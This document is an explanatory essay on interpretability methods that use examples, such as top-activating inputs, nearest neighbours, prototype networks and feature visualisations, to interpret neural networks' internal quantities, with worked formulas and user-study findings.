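# How examples are used to interpret the internal quantities of AI models

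## The problem of reading a model's internal numbers

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, turns that list into another, and repeats this until the last list gives an answer. Its designers choose the training procedure, which determines how the network computes these numbers but doesn't assign a meaning to any of them. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers represent. In much of their work, an inspector, who may be a person or an AI model standing in for one, links a number to something recognisable, such as the photographs that make it largest, and tries to work out its meaning from those.

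A small planning model shows why inspectors need examples to interpret a model's internal numbers. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict how a scene changes when an agent acts in it. In one task, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a target position. An encoder turns each video frame into a vector of 192 numbers, and a predictor uses that vector and an action to forecast the next frame's vector. Training penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the encoder's vector for the real next frame, without ever reconstructing an image. A second term stops the encoder from giving every frame the same vector. To plan, the model encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final vector is close to the goal's.

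An inspector who halts the model halfway through a plan and prints its current forecast gets 192 positive and negative numbers, and can't tell where the block will be by looking at them. Yet vectors of this kind do contain that information. Maes and colleagues trained a small extra network, called a probe, to estimate the block's location from the vectors of real frames, and its estimates correlated with the true location at 0.999. A similar probe for the block's angle reached 0.990. But a probe only estimates a quantity the inspector has already thought to look for, and training one requires a supply of correct answers. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026), which presents a faster controller built on the same model, describes what the controller minimises as "a distance between vectors no one can look at".

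### Four kinds of latent quantity

A latent quantity is a number or vector that a model computes internally and that a person can't interpret just by looking at it. The simplest kind is the activation of a single neuron. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, defines this activation as $a_i^l(x)$, the value that neuron $i$ in layer $l$ takes for an image $x$. It measures how strongly the neuron responds to the image.

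Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things a person would call unrelated. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason researchers have moved towards other units, especially directions. The vectors that a layer can produce form a latent space with one axis for each number in the vector, and a direction is a line through that space. If $\phi$ is a unit vector along the line and $h(x)$ is the model's vector for input $x$, the input's value along the direction is the dot product $\phi^\top h(x)$. A neuron is the special case in which the line runs along an axis.

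There are infinitely many directions, so inspectors need a way to pick some out. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations. From each activation vector $x$ it computes a long list of values $f_i(x)$, none of them negative, and then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W_i$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes every value above zero, so only a few terms of the sum are active at a time. The direction given by each $W_i$ is a sparse autoencoder feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructed vectors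 accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Barez and colleagues (2026) still count such dead features among the method's problems, along with duplicate features and features that change when training starts from a different random seed.

The forecast in the Push-T case is another kind of latent quantity, a predicted representation. It stands for a frame that doesn't exist yet, so no input produced it and the inspector has no picture to compare it with. The prediction may also be wrong.

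### Axes without labels, scales without units

Why can't an inspector simply learn what the 57th number means, as a pilot learns a dial? In many layers the axes are arbitrary, and a short piece of algebra shows it. Suppose a later layer reads a vector $x$ by multiplying it with a weight matrix $W$. Replace every $x$ by $Rx$, where $R$ is any invertible matrix, and replace $W$ by $WR^{-1}$. The layer then computes

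$$WR^{-1}Rx = Wx,$$

which is what it computed before. If one also multiplies $R$ into the matrices that write to $x$, the whole network gives the same output for every input while each coordinate holds a different number. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, set out this argument for the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. They also tried it out. They took a language model of about 200 million parameters, with a normalisation step altered so that it treats all directions alike, and rotated it at random. Its test loss, about 3.02 to begin with, barely moved, and the changes were much smaller than the differences between models trained from different random seeds.

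Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer of a trained model had between 20 and 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extremely large values. This shouldn't happen if no axis is special, as the algebra implies. They provisionally blamed the Adam optimiser, the training routine, because it adjusts each stored weight on its own scale. Such an outlier coordinate results from how the model was trained, and its size doesn't indicate a meaning. In some other layers, the axes do matter to the computation. Inside a transformer's MLP blocks, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the output. Barez and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis. A single neuron there is more likely to have a meaning of its own, although it isn't labelled with one.

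The same argument applies to the Push-T model. Rotating the forecast and the actual vector together doesn't change the distance between them. The second term of the loss pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in every direction, so rotation doesn't change that target either. The loss therefore doesn't reserve an axis for the angle of the block.

The size of a latent quantity is no easier to interpret. In a sparse autoencoder, halving all the values $f_i(x)$ and doubling the vectors $W_i$ would leave the rebuilt activations unchanged. Templeton and colleagues therefore multiply each value by the length of its vector, after first rescaling the model's activations to a standard average size. These conventions are sensible, but a feature activation of 8 could have a different value under others.

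Bansal and colleagues had not measured how latent distance converts to pixels when they diagnosed a fault in their controller. The first version succeeded in 52% of Push-T episodes when it replanned after every step, and a formula fitted to its progress implied that it would settle at a latent distance of roughly 0.10 from the goal however long it ran. A corrected version succeeded in 94%, with a settling point near 0.04. The task allows an error of 20 pixels, and they inferred from the success rates that a latent distance of 0.10 exceeded that limit.

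### Three ways to attach an example

An inspector can compare a model's internal values even without labels or units. A neuron takes a higher value on one photograph than on another, and a vector lies closer to the vectors of some images than to those of others. Inspectors use these comparisons to make associations. An association links a latent quantity to one or more examples that someone offers to show what the quantity stands for. Inspectors make associations in three ways.

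An inspector can select real inputs by running a corpus, a large collection of texts or images, through the model and keeping those that give the quantity its highest values, called its top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues present one feature through excerpts from its top 20 texts, and the excerpts shown all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. For a predicted representation, the natural choice is the nearest neighbour. In *UniJEPA* (2026), a study of another model that predicts in latent space, the researchers had the model forecast the effect of a change such as higher contrast, and retrieved the real images closest to the forecast. Those images showed the expected shift in brightness and hue, although the model never produces pixels. The rule for choosing which inputs to show affects what the inspector concludes.

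Researchers can build a synthetic example by using an optimiser to adjust an input step by step until the quantity they are studying takes a high value. A real photograph contains whatever was in front of the camera, so the photographs that most activate a neuron that responds to dogs may all contain grass merely because dogs stand on it. An optimiser should add grass only if grass raises the value, but it can produce unrecognisable images. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that the constraints researchers add to make the images look natural may introduce artefacts.

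Researchers can also decode the vector by training another model, the decoder, to turn it into something readable. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a decoder that maps a video model's predictions to images, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a language model's activations into English sentences. The resulting reconstruction depends on the decoder as well as the vector, and a decoder can lose detail or add detail that isn't in the vector.

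### Semantic dictionaries

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) made associating neurons with pictures a general way to display a network. It used GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network runs the same set of detectors, called channels, at every position in the image, so a patch showing a Labrador's ear has a value for each of several hundred channels. Printed out, these values are just a list of channel indices and numbers. A semantic dictionary replaces each index with a picture. Olah and colleagues made a synthetic image for every neuron, paired it with the neuron's activation, and sorted the pairs by activation size. The images for the largest activations come first, and many of them resemble familiar things such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur.

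They call these pictures canonical examples, and they warn that labelling a picture "floppy ear" and then working with the words is "a lossy operation". GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in how far the ear droops, how long it is and what surrounds it. One caption would fit them all and hide these differences. Other things look familiar but have no handy name, and they give the example of the column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippling water. A network may also learn abstractions that are alien to people and that we have no words for. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural description in human terms.

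The warning is sound, but pictures have a weakness too. An image of a drooping ear also shows brown fur, a curved edge and a certain texture, and you can't tell from the image alone which of these the detector responds to. A caption leaves out information, but it commits the inspector to one answer, which can be shown to be false.

Olah and colleagues chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, but even there some neurons responded to a mixture of things, such as cats and cars. A single icon for such a neuron would be misleading. They noted that a dictionary can use any set of directions instead of neurons. Displays of sparse autoencoder features now do much the same thing, with the texts that most activate each feature as the entries.

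### The example, the reading and the fact

For one of those floppy-ear channels, the example is the picture beside it, together with the claim that this picture gives the channel a high value. Anyone can check that claim by running the network. The reading is the inspector's hypothesis about what the channel represents, in this case floppy ears. The fact about the model is what raises the channel's value, across all the inputs the network might receive, and what the rest of the network does with that value.

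Accurate examples can still lead to a wrong interpretation. Suppose every picture in the set drives the channel to its maximum and shows a floppy ear. Every picture also shows a soft brown flap hanging beside something lighter, so the channel could be responding to either. A photograph of a brown sock on a washing line would distinguish the two hypotheses, but the set doesn't include one. Räz traces the problem to an old philosophical distinction between a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, and its meaning. Examples supply only part of the extension, and many meanings fit that part. In his illustration, an image region that a person takes for an airplane may register in the network as a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

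An inspector can correctly identify what activates a channel and still be wrong about how the model uses it. Even if a channel in GoogLeNet activates only for floppy ears, the network may not rely on it to recognise Labradors, because later layers might not use it. Olah and colleagues estimated a channel's contribution by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output changes with it, and found that a floppy-ear detector contributed to the answer "Labrador retriever". This method is a linear approximation, and they said that none of the available methods for assigning such credit seemed quite right. A firmer test would be to change the channel's value and observe the effect on the answer.

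Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. A latent quantity is a vehicle, and a reading is a guess at its content. Philosophers have long argued over what would make such a guess true, such as why an inner state should count as representing cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes three criteria, called Information, Use and Misrepresentation. For the ear channel, these roughly require that its value carries information about floppy ears, that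 the rest of the network uses that value, and that the channel can be wrong, for example by firing at the sock and nudging the network towards "Labrador". Examples of the channel at its highest are mainly evidence about the first criterion.

Some recent methods deliberately separate proposing an interpretation from testing it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* picks images on which a neuron is consistently active, uses them to generate hypotheses about the neuron's concept, and then checks those hypotheses separately. Templeton and colleagues similarly treated the Golden Gate Bridge feature's top texts as suggesting an interpretation. They then set out to show that the bridge is reliably present in the context whenever the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour to match.

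## Selecting real inputs as examples

Templeton and colleagues searched a corpus to find the texts on which they based their Golden Gate Bridge interpretation. Any such search needs a rule for ranking inputs, and anyone interpreting the examples has to know that rule to understand what they have in common.

The simplest rule picks top-activating examples. Given a direction $\phi$ and a corpus $\mathcal{C}$, the inspector ranks every input $x$ by the dot product of its vector $h(x)$ with $\phi$ and keeps the first $k$:

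$$T_k(\phi) = \text{the } k \text{ inputs } x \in \mathcal{C} \text{ with the largest } \phi^\top h(x)$$

A language model computes a vector for every token, so inspectors usually rank a text by its highest-valued token.

The dot product equals the length of $h(x)$ times the cosine of its angle to the direction. A vector of length 10 at 60 degrees to $\phi$ scores 5 and outranks a vector of length 4 that points along $\phi$. Dividing by length removes this effect, but a later layer that takes a dot product with the direction uses the undivided value. The top examples also depend on the corpus. If the corpus contains only photographs of birds, every direction in the model will have birds as its top examples.

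### Nearest neighbours

When the latent quantity is a whole vector $v$, such as the forecast in the Push-T task, an inspector can look for the inputs whose vectors lie closest to it:

$$N_k(v) = \text{the } k \text{ inputs } x \in \mathcal{C} \text{ with the smallest } \lVert h(x) - v \rVert_2$$

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of explanations that use real data, points out that distances between raw inputs describe the dataset more than the model. Researchers have therefore searched for examples in the model's latent space, often in its last hidden layer, and some rank them by cosine similarity instead of distance.

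A search of this kind always returns $k$ neighbours, even if the corpus contains nothing close to $v$. A neighbour is also a confusing example if the model gives it a different label from the input under study, as may happen. The inspector may not see why the model places two inputs close together. In an example from Poché and colleagues, two objects are both red and round, and a person thinks the model matched them by colour when it used their shape.

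*PRIME* (2023), a study of how image classifiers fail, measured this mismatch on photographs that people had tagged with attributes, 40 per image for faces and 312 for birds. An image shared far fewer tags with its neighbours in the model's latent space than with its neighbours in the space of tags. Some of that gap is built into the comparison, because neighbours in tag space are the images with the most matching tags. Even so, the result shows that a person wouldn't necessarily describe images with neighbouring vectors alike.

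### SimplEx: a vector as a mixture of examples

A list of neighbours doesn't show how much each one contributes, or whether together they account for the vector. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, address both problems with a method called SimplEx. It approximates a latent vector $h$ by a weighted mixture of corpus vectors $h^1, \dots, h^C$:

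$$\hat{h} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} w^c h^c, \qquad w^c \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{c=1}^{C} w^c = 1$$

An optimiser finds the weights that bring $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. The remaining distance, $r = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert$, is the corpus residual.

Suppose a digit classifier has a two-dimensional latent space and the corpus contains three images: a 4 at $(0,0)$, a 7 at $(4,0)$ and a 9 at $(0,4)$. The model places a new image at $(1,2)$. Only one set of weights reproduces it:

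$$0.25\,(0,0) + 0.25\,(4,0) + 0.5\,(0,4) = (1,2)$$

The residual is zero, so the three weighted examples add up exactly to the vector. The 9 has twice the weight of the 4, although they are equally far from the new image (about 2.24 units). A weight measures how much an example contributes to the sum rather than its distance from the new image.

Now suppose another image lies at $(3,3)$, outside the triangle that the corpus spans. The best mixture is half 7 and half 9, which lies at $(2,2)$ and leaves a residual of about 1.41. An image exactly at $(2,2)$ would get the same weights with no residual. Someone who saw only the weights would think the two images were equivalent, although the mixture reproduces only the one at $(2,2)$ exactly.

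The weights can also be ambiguous. In an example from Crabbé and colleagues, the third corpus vector lies halfway between the other two. The vector $0.75h^1 + 0.25h^2$ is then also $0.5h^1 + 0.5h^3$, so two inspectors could report different mixtures and both be right. The mixture is guaranteed to be unique if no corpus vector is redundant in this way, which limits the corpus to one more example than the latent space has dimensions. For the 192-dimensional space of the Push-T model, the limit would be 193 examples.

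If the rest of the model is linear, its output for the mixture is the same weighted average of its outputs for the examples. The error in the output is then at most the residual times a constant that depends on the last layer. Crabbé and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts death from prostate cancer, with a corpus of 100 patients, and on a digit classifier, with 1,000 images. In both, about five examples were enough to rebuild a typical test vector almost exactly. Averaging the nearest neighbours gave a worse fit, and adding more neighbours made the fit worse still.

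They also used the residual to find patients unlike those in the cancer model's training data. They mixed 100 American patients with 100 British ones, who were generally older and at earlier clinical stages, and rebuilt every vector from an American corpus. Sorting by residual picked out the British patients more reliably than the neighbour-based methods did. When they repeated the test with a digit classifier and images of letters, SimplEx had no clear advantage.

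The choice of corpus can greatly change the explanation, even for the same model and vector. In one case, the model had misclassified a British patient. When his vector was rebuilt from American patients, it was a mixture of very similar cases that the model had all classified correctly, which would reassure a doctor. When it was rebuilt from British patients, it drew mostly on a man whom the model had also misclassified.

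Crabbé and colleagues showed one worked case to ten clinicians. Six agreed that the weights were important and three disagreed. Nine agreed that it was important to know which features make two patients similar. SimplEx estimates this by gradually changing a baseline patient into the corpus patient and adding up each feature's effect on the latent vector. The study collected the clinicians' opinions of the display but didn't test whether it helped them predict the model's behaviour.

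### "This looks like that"

An inspector applies all of these rules to a finished model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the examples into the network itself. Their ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, converts an image into a grid of vectors, one for each region. It also learns a set of prototype vectors for each class. For a region vector $z$ and a prototype $p$, it computes the similarity score

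$$s(z, p) = \log \frac{\lVert z - p \rVert_2 + 1}{\lVert z - p \rVert_2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. The score is highest, at $\log(1/\epsilon)$, when the two vectors coincide, and falls towards zero as they move apart. The network keeps each prototype's best score over all regions, and a final layer adds up the scores with learned weights to give a total for each class.

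During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so every prototype corresponds to part of a real image. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the bird in one photograph is classified as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like the prototypical head and wing bars of that species.

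Anyone can check the addition, but the words "looks like" may mislead, because the score measures the distance between two latent vectors. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that the explanation is interpretable only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested this equivalence in both directions, using networks trained on photographs of 200 bird species.

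An optimiser can find patches that only the network treats as similar. In one photograph, the network had matched a prototype of a head to the bird's head. The optimiser altered pixels in the relevant patches to lower the score at the head and raise it at the stomach. It changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which is too little for a person to see. The network then matched the head prototype to the stomach, with a higher score than before, and still classified the species correctly.

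To test the opposite direction, they compressed the training photographs of 100 species as low-quality JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. A compressed test photograph from one of the affected species matched its prototype strongly. The uncompressed original looks nearly the same to a person, but it scored much lower. The network had learned to rely on compression artefacts, and the pair of pictures offered as an explanation did not show this.

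The JPEG result is more worrying in practice, because a dataset assembled from two hospitals could easily have a different file format for each diagnosis, whereas optimised noise doesn't occur by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they found that adversarial training and data augmentation made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy. Deliberate manipulation can make prototypes much more misleading. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a prototype network that classifies bird species with 85% accuracy while its displayed prototypes are pictures of cars.

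### How people judge the matches

A network's similarity scores can differ from people's judgments even without tampering. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of visual explanations with 950 participants. Some participants rated how similar prototypes were to the patches a network had matched them with. For ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, they found no significant relationship either.

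Participants still found the explanations persuasive, believing 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones. When they saw explanations for four candidate species and had to pick the right species, they succeeded 54.5% of the time on images that the network had classified correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected to parts of this design because people use rating scales differently and the rectangles around the patches often covered more than the region that had produced the score. They instead outlined the region itself and asked people to choose between pairs. They asked separately whether a prototype marked a recognisable, relevant part of the subject and whether it resembled the patch that the network had matched it with.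 The table gives the share of cases in which people said yes, over three datasets of birds, cars and animals.

| Network | Prototype is clear by itself | Prototype resembles the matched patch |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

ProtoTree's prototypes were nearly always clear pictures, but people saw a resemblance in only about a third of its matches. Someone who judges such a network by browsing its prototypes will overestimate how well they understand it.

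In another experiment, people guessed ProtoPNet's prediction correctly 96% of the time from its ten strongest prototypes. But the display included a class number and a confidence level for every prototype, so a participant could reach the answer by tallying the numbers without comparing any pictures.

A single patch doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced the match, so some newer prototype networks show several patches for each prototype, and one treats colour separately. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on these models. It concludes that extra patches make the pattern clearer but viewers must still interpret it, and that the gap between the two kinds of similarity remains unresolved.

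*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a way for users to repair a prototype. Users look at a set of its patches and say whether they could divide the patches into distinct groups. If they can, they label each patch as concept A, concept B or something else, and the system replaces the inconsistent prototype with two new ones. The users then judge whether each new set of patches is more consistent than the original set.

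*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reports the best published result. Its system is built on a frozen vision model and describes each image with at most 16 prototypes from a bank of 1,024. Each location in the image belongs to exactly one prototype, so prototypes can't overlap. In a study, 120 participants saw a prototype and picked which of four regions in a new image it corresponded to. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 60% and 53% for two earlier systems. Only one region was correct, so a tendency to agree with whatever was on the screen wouldn't have helped them.

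People still got almost one match in three wrong. The pictures also don't show everything the system uses. Pardyl and colleagues store a second code for each region, which records how the region differs from its prototype, and removing these codes lowered classification accuracy by 12.2 percentage points.

### Prototypes with criticisms

The word "prototype" also has an older and looser meaning, a typical member of a dataset. Typical members hide the exceptions. In 2016 Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo proposed showing people criticisms as well, meaning inputs that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, starts by choosing $m$ prototypes $z_i$ from $n$ data points $x_i$. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) gives the quantity that it minimises, the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

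$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $k$ is a function that measures the similarity of two points. The opening term penalises prototypes that resemble one another, and the middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many data points. The last term doesn't depend on the choice. The method adds prototypes one at a time, always taking the point that lowers the total most. It then looks for criticisms with a witness function, which compares a point's average similarity to the data with its average similarity to the prototypes:

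$$\text{witness}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} k(x, z_j)$$

Criticisms are points where this value is far from zero.

In a hypothetical example, 100 photographs strongly activate GoogLeNet's floppy-ear channel: 30 of spaniels, 30 of beagles, 30 of basset hounds and 10 of leather bags with a hanging flap. Similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The best three prototypes are one dog of each breed, and an inspector who sees only these will conclude that the channel detects floppy ears. The witness function is $0.3 - 0.33 = -0.03$ for a dog and $0.1 - 0 = 0.1$ for a bag. The method therefore selects a bag as the first criticism, and that one picture is enough to put the inspector's conclusion in doubt.

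The example works only because the search started from images that activate the channel. Poché and colleagues note that researchers mostly select prototypes of this kind without using a model. Prototypes selected this way summarise the data. Criticisms describe a model's latent space only if the similarity function compares latent vectors.

There is little evidence that criticisms help people. *SAMOSA* (2025) recounts the original pilot study, in which participants classified inputs most accurately when they had both prototypes and criticisms. A later user test in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) did not find this benefit. Participants scored 50.6 with MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms and 53.2 with its prototypes alone. They scored 57.1 when the researchers chose the examples by attacking the model. The prototypes were images the model still classified correctly after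 ten steps of adversarial change, and the criticisms were images it misclassified after one. This method may have done better because it tests the model on every image.

### Do examples help the people who see them?

The largest of these user studies took place on QuickDraw, a website where people sketch an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) gave 1,150 users explanations made of drawings from the network's training set. Normative explanations showed how other people had drawn the intended object, while comparative explanations showed drawings that resembled the user's but depicted other objects.

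When the network failed to recognise a sketch, users who received normative explanations felt that they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative explanations didn't always improve users' opinions. Cai and colleagues suggest that these sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people. Someone inspecting the network might prefer comparative explanations, because a surprising neighbour is evidence about which drawings the network confuses, whereas a typical drawing of the right object mostly shows how other people draw it. The study measured how people felt about the system, and they could feel better informed without having learned much about it.

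In *Position*, Dodge (2022) argues that designers should generally avoid case-based explanation, which justifies a model's output by pointing to similar training cases. In one of his examples, the training set contained ten people identical to a defendant called Iliana, and six of them reoffended. He cites two studies in which people rated such explanations worse than the alternatives, including one of his own in which participants found them the least fair of four styles. In a third study he cites, explanations by example persuaded users to follow a system's advice even when it was wrong, and didn't improve their performance.

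Poché and colleagues read the literature differently, citing user studies in which participants found similar examples more convincing than other explanations. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people can find an example convincing without being better at spotting errors. Kim and colleagues found the same with prototypes.

Dodge objects more fundamentally that most models don't classify an input by comparing it with similar cases. An explanation that implies they do can contradict itself. For 16% of the test data in his earlier study, for instance, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the label that the model predicted. Distance is also an unreliable guide, because moving the same distance can cross the model's decision boundary in one part of the space but not in another. He adds that training data may be private or no longer available. He makes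 an exception for models that do classify by nearest neighbours.

Su, Li and Lease (2023) study that exception in *Interpretable by Design*. They remove the last layer of a trained language model and let a simple classifier, such as a nearest-neighbour vote, predict from the model's latent vectors. The neighbours shown to the user are then the ones that determined the answer. Across three language models and two tasks, accuracy was mostly similar to that of the original networks. Su and colleagues also point out that several earlier studies with negative results, including both of the fairness studies that Dodge cites, used case-based systems that did not give faithful explanations. People may have disliked those particular explanations rather than examples in general.

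This answers the charge that the explanation is false, but only for the new classifier, whose predictions often differ from the original model's. The ambiguity in the example of the red and round objects also remains, since a user can know exactly which neighbours voted and still not know what made them neighbours. Someone inspecting a latent space is in a better position than Iliana's judge in one respect, because calculation establishes which inputs have the closest vectors, whatever the model does next. Dodge's charge of unsoundness applies only when someone presents those inputs as the reason for a decision. The data problem is also milder, because SimplEx accepts any corpus the inspector chooses and doesn't need the training set.

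## Building synthetic inputs, and how they compare with real ones

A search through a corpus can return only inputs that are already in it. Researchers can also build synthetic examples, mostly by activation maximisation, which starts from random noise and changes it to raise the activation of a unit, such as a neuron or a channel. They call the resulting image a feature visualisation.

### From noise to a picture

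Let $a(x)$ be the unit's activation for an image $x$. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general objective as

$$x^\star = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where $R$ is a regulariser, a penalty for images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts.

Training a network changes its weights to suit a set of images. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The gradient of the objective has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, giving the rate at which the objective would rise if that value rose. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. The optimiser moves them all a small step along the gradient, computes the gradient again at the new image, and repeats:

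$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x \big[ a(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t) \big]$$

The step size is $\eta$, and Fel and colleagues take 256 steps.

In principle, building an input by gradient ascent separates what causes a unit's activation from what merely accompanies it, such as the grass in photographs of dogs. Suppose two numbers describe an image, the amount of floppy ear $e$ and the amount of grass $g$, and a unit computes $3e$. The gradient with respect to $(e, g)$ is $(3, 0)$, so each step adds ear and leaves the grass unchanged. If the unit computed $3e + 0.5g$ instead, each step would correctly add grass too, at a sixth of the rate of ear, because grass would then contribute to the activation.

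In real networks, an optimiser without a regulariser tends to produce images that look like noise to a person, because tiny changes to many pixels add up. For example, if a unit sums all 150,528 values with weights of +1 or −1, shifting every value by 1/255 of its range in whichever direction raises the activation will raise it by about 590. The shift is too small to see, but it has the same effect as switching 590 values from their minimum to their maximum.

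Early regularisers suppressed fine detail directly, for example by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. This also removes real edges, which the unit may respond to. In 2017 Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published the method that most of the experiments below use. It represents the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and the optimiser adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, with the coarse ones amplified. At every step it also shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random, so it maximises the average activation over these transformations. That average is low for a pattern that activates the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place.

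Some researchers restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce. The results look realistic, but Fel and colleagues object that nobody can then tell the generator's contribution from that of the network under study. For example, suppose the ear-and-grass unit again computes $3e$, and the generator has learned from dog photographs, which in effect imposes a penalty of $(e-g)^2$ on ears without matching grass. The gradient for grass is now $2(e-g)$, which is positive whenever there is more ear than grass. The difference settles at 0.75, and from then on both amounts rise at the same rate, so the finished picture is full of grass even though grass has no effect on the unit.

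Fel and colleagues wanted to make legible pictures without a generator. They had noticed that the 2017 method fails on recent networks however many transformations one adds, and that its images for a vision transformer contain far more fine detail than photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of each of the waves that make up an image at its average over a large set of photographs. The optimiser can change only the phases, which determine where the crests fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the optimiser can still produce recognisable images, while the fixed strengths prevent it from filling them with fine noise. MACO needs only two transformations, random cropping and added noise.

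Making synthetic images more legible lowers the activation they produce. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and then the noise, the target unit's activation rose from about 5 to 8 and then to almost 12, but the images looked less like photographs. The image an inspector sees is therefore a compromise between high activation and natural appearance, and its activation may be far below the unit's maximum.

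### Choosing between two photographs

Researchers had used synthetic images for years before anyone measured what people learn from images of a network's intermediate units. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked participants to study reference images for a channel of GoogLeNet and then choose which of two new photographs activates it more, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The reference images were either synthetic images made with the 2017 method or real photographs with extreme activations. The researchers included the photographs as a simple baseline for the synthetic images.

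Participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images. In the first experiment, ten participants saw nine high-activating and nine low-activating reference images for each channel. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, and were close to chance with no references. They were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment repeated this condition with 23 participants, and the gap was wider, at 91% against 72%. When participants saw only one high-activating image, they scored 73% with a photograph and 65% with a synthetic image.

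Borowski and colleagues expected people who knew about such networks to do better than lay people, but found no significant difference. They also checked whether published visualisations make the method look better than it is because researchers hand-pick interpretable channels. Hand-picked channels were slightly easier than random ones, but not significantly so. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and some found them exhausting to interpret. Borowski and colleagues were themselves often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

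Using real test images may give real reference images an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues answer that inspectors mostly want to know how a unit responds to natural inputs, so the test resembles how the references are used in practice. Advocates of synthetic images had also argued that these images show more precisely what a unit detects because they aren't restricted to natural images, and that precision should have helped in this test.

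### Why these scores are an upper bound

Borowski and colleagues chose the two test photographs from opposite ends of the channel's range to obtain the best performance the references could support. For the floppy-ear channel, a pair might be a close-up of a spaniel and a photograph of a bridge. A participant who thinks the channel detects floppy ears will pick the spaniel, but so will one who thinks it detects brown fur, or dogs, or animals. Pairing the spaniel with a fox would distinguish these hypotheses. Most images that a network processes lie between the extremes, so people are probably worse at predicting a unit's activation in general than the 92% figure suggests.

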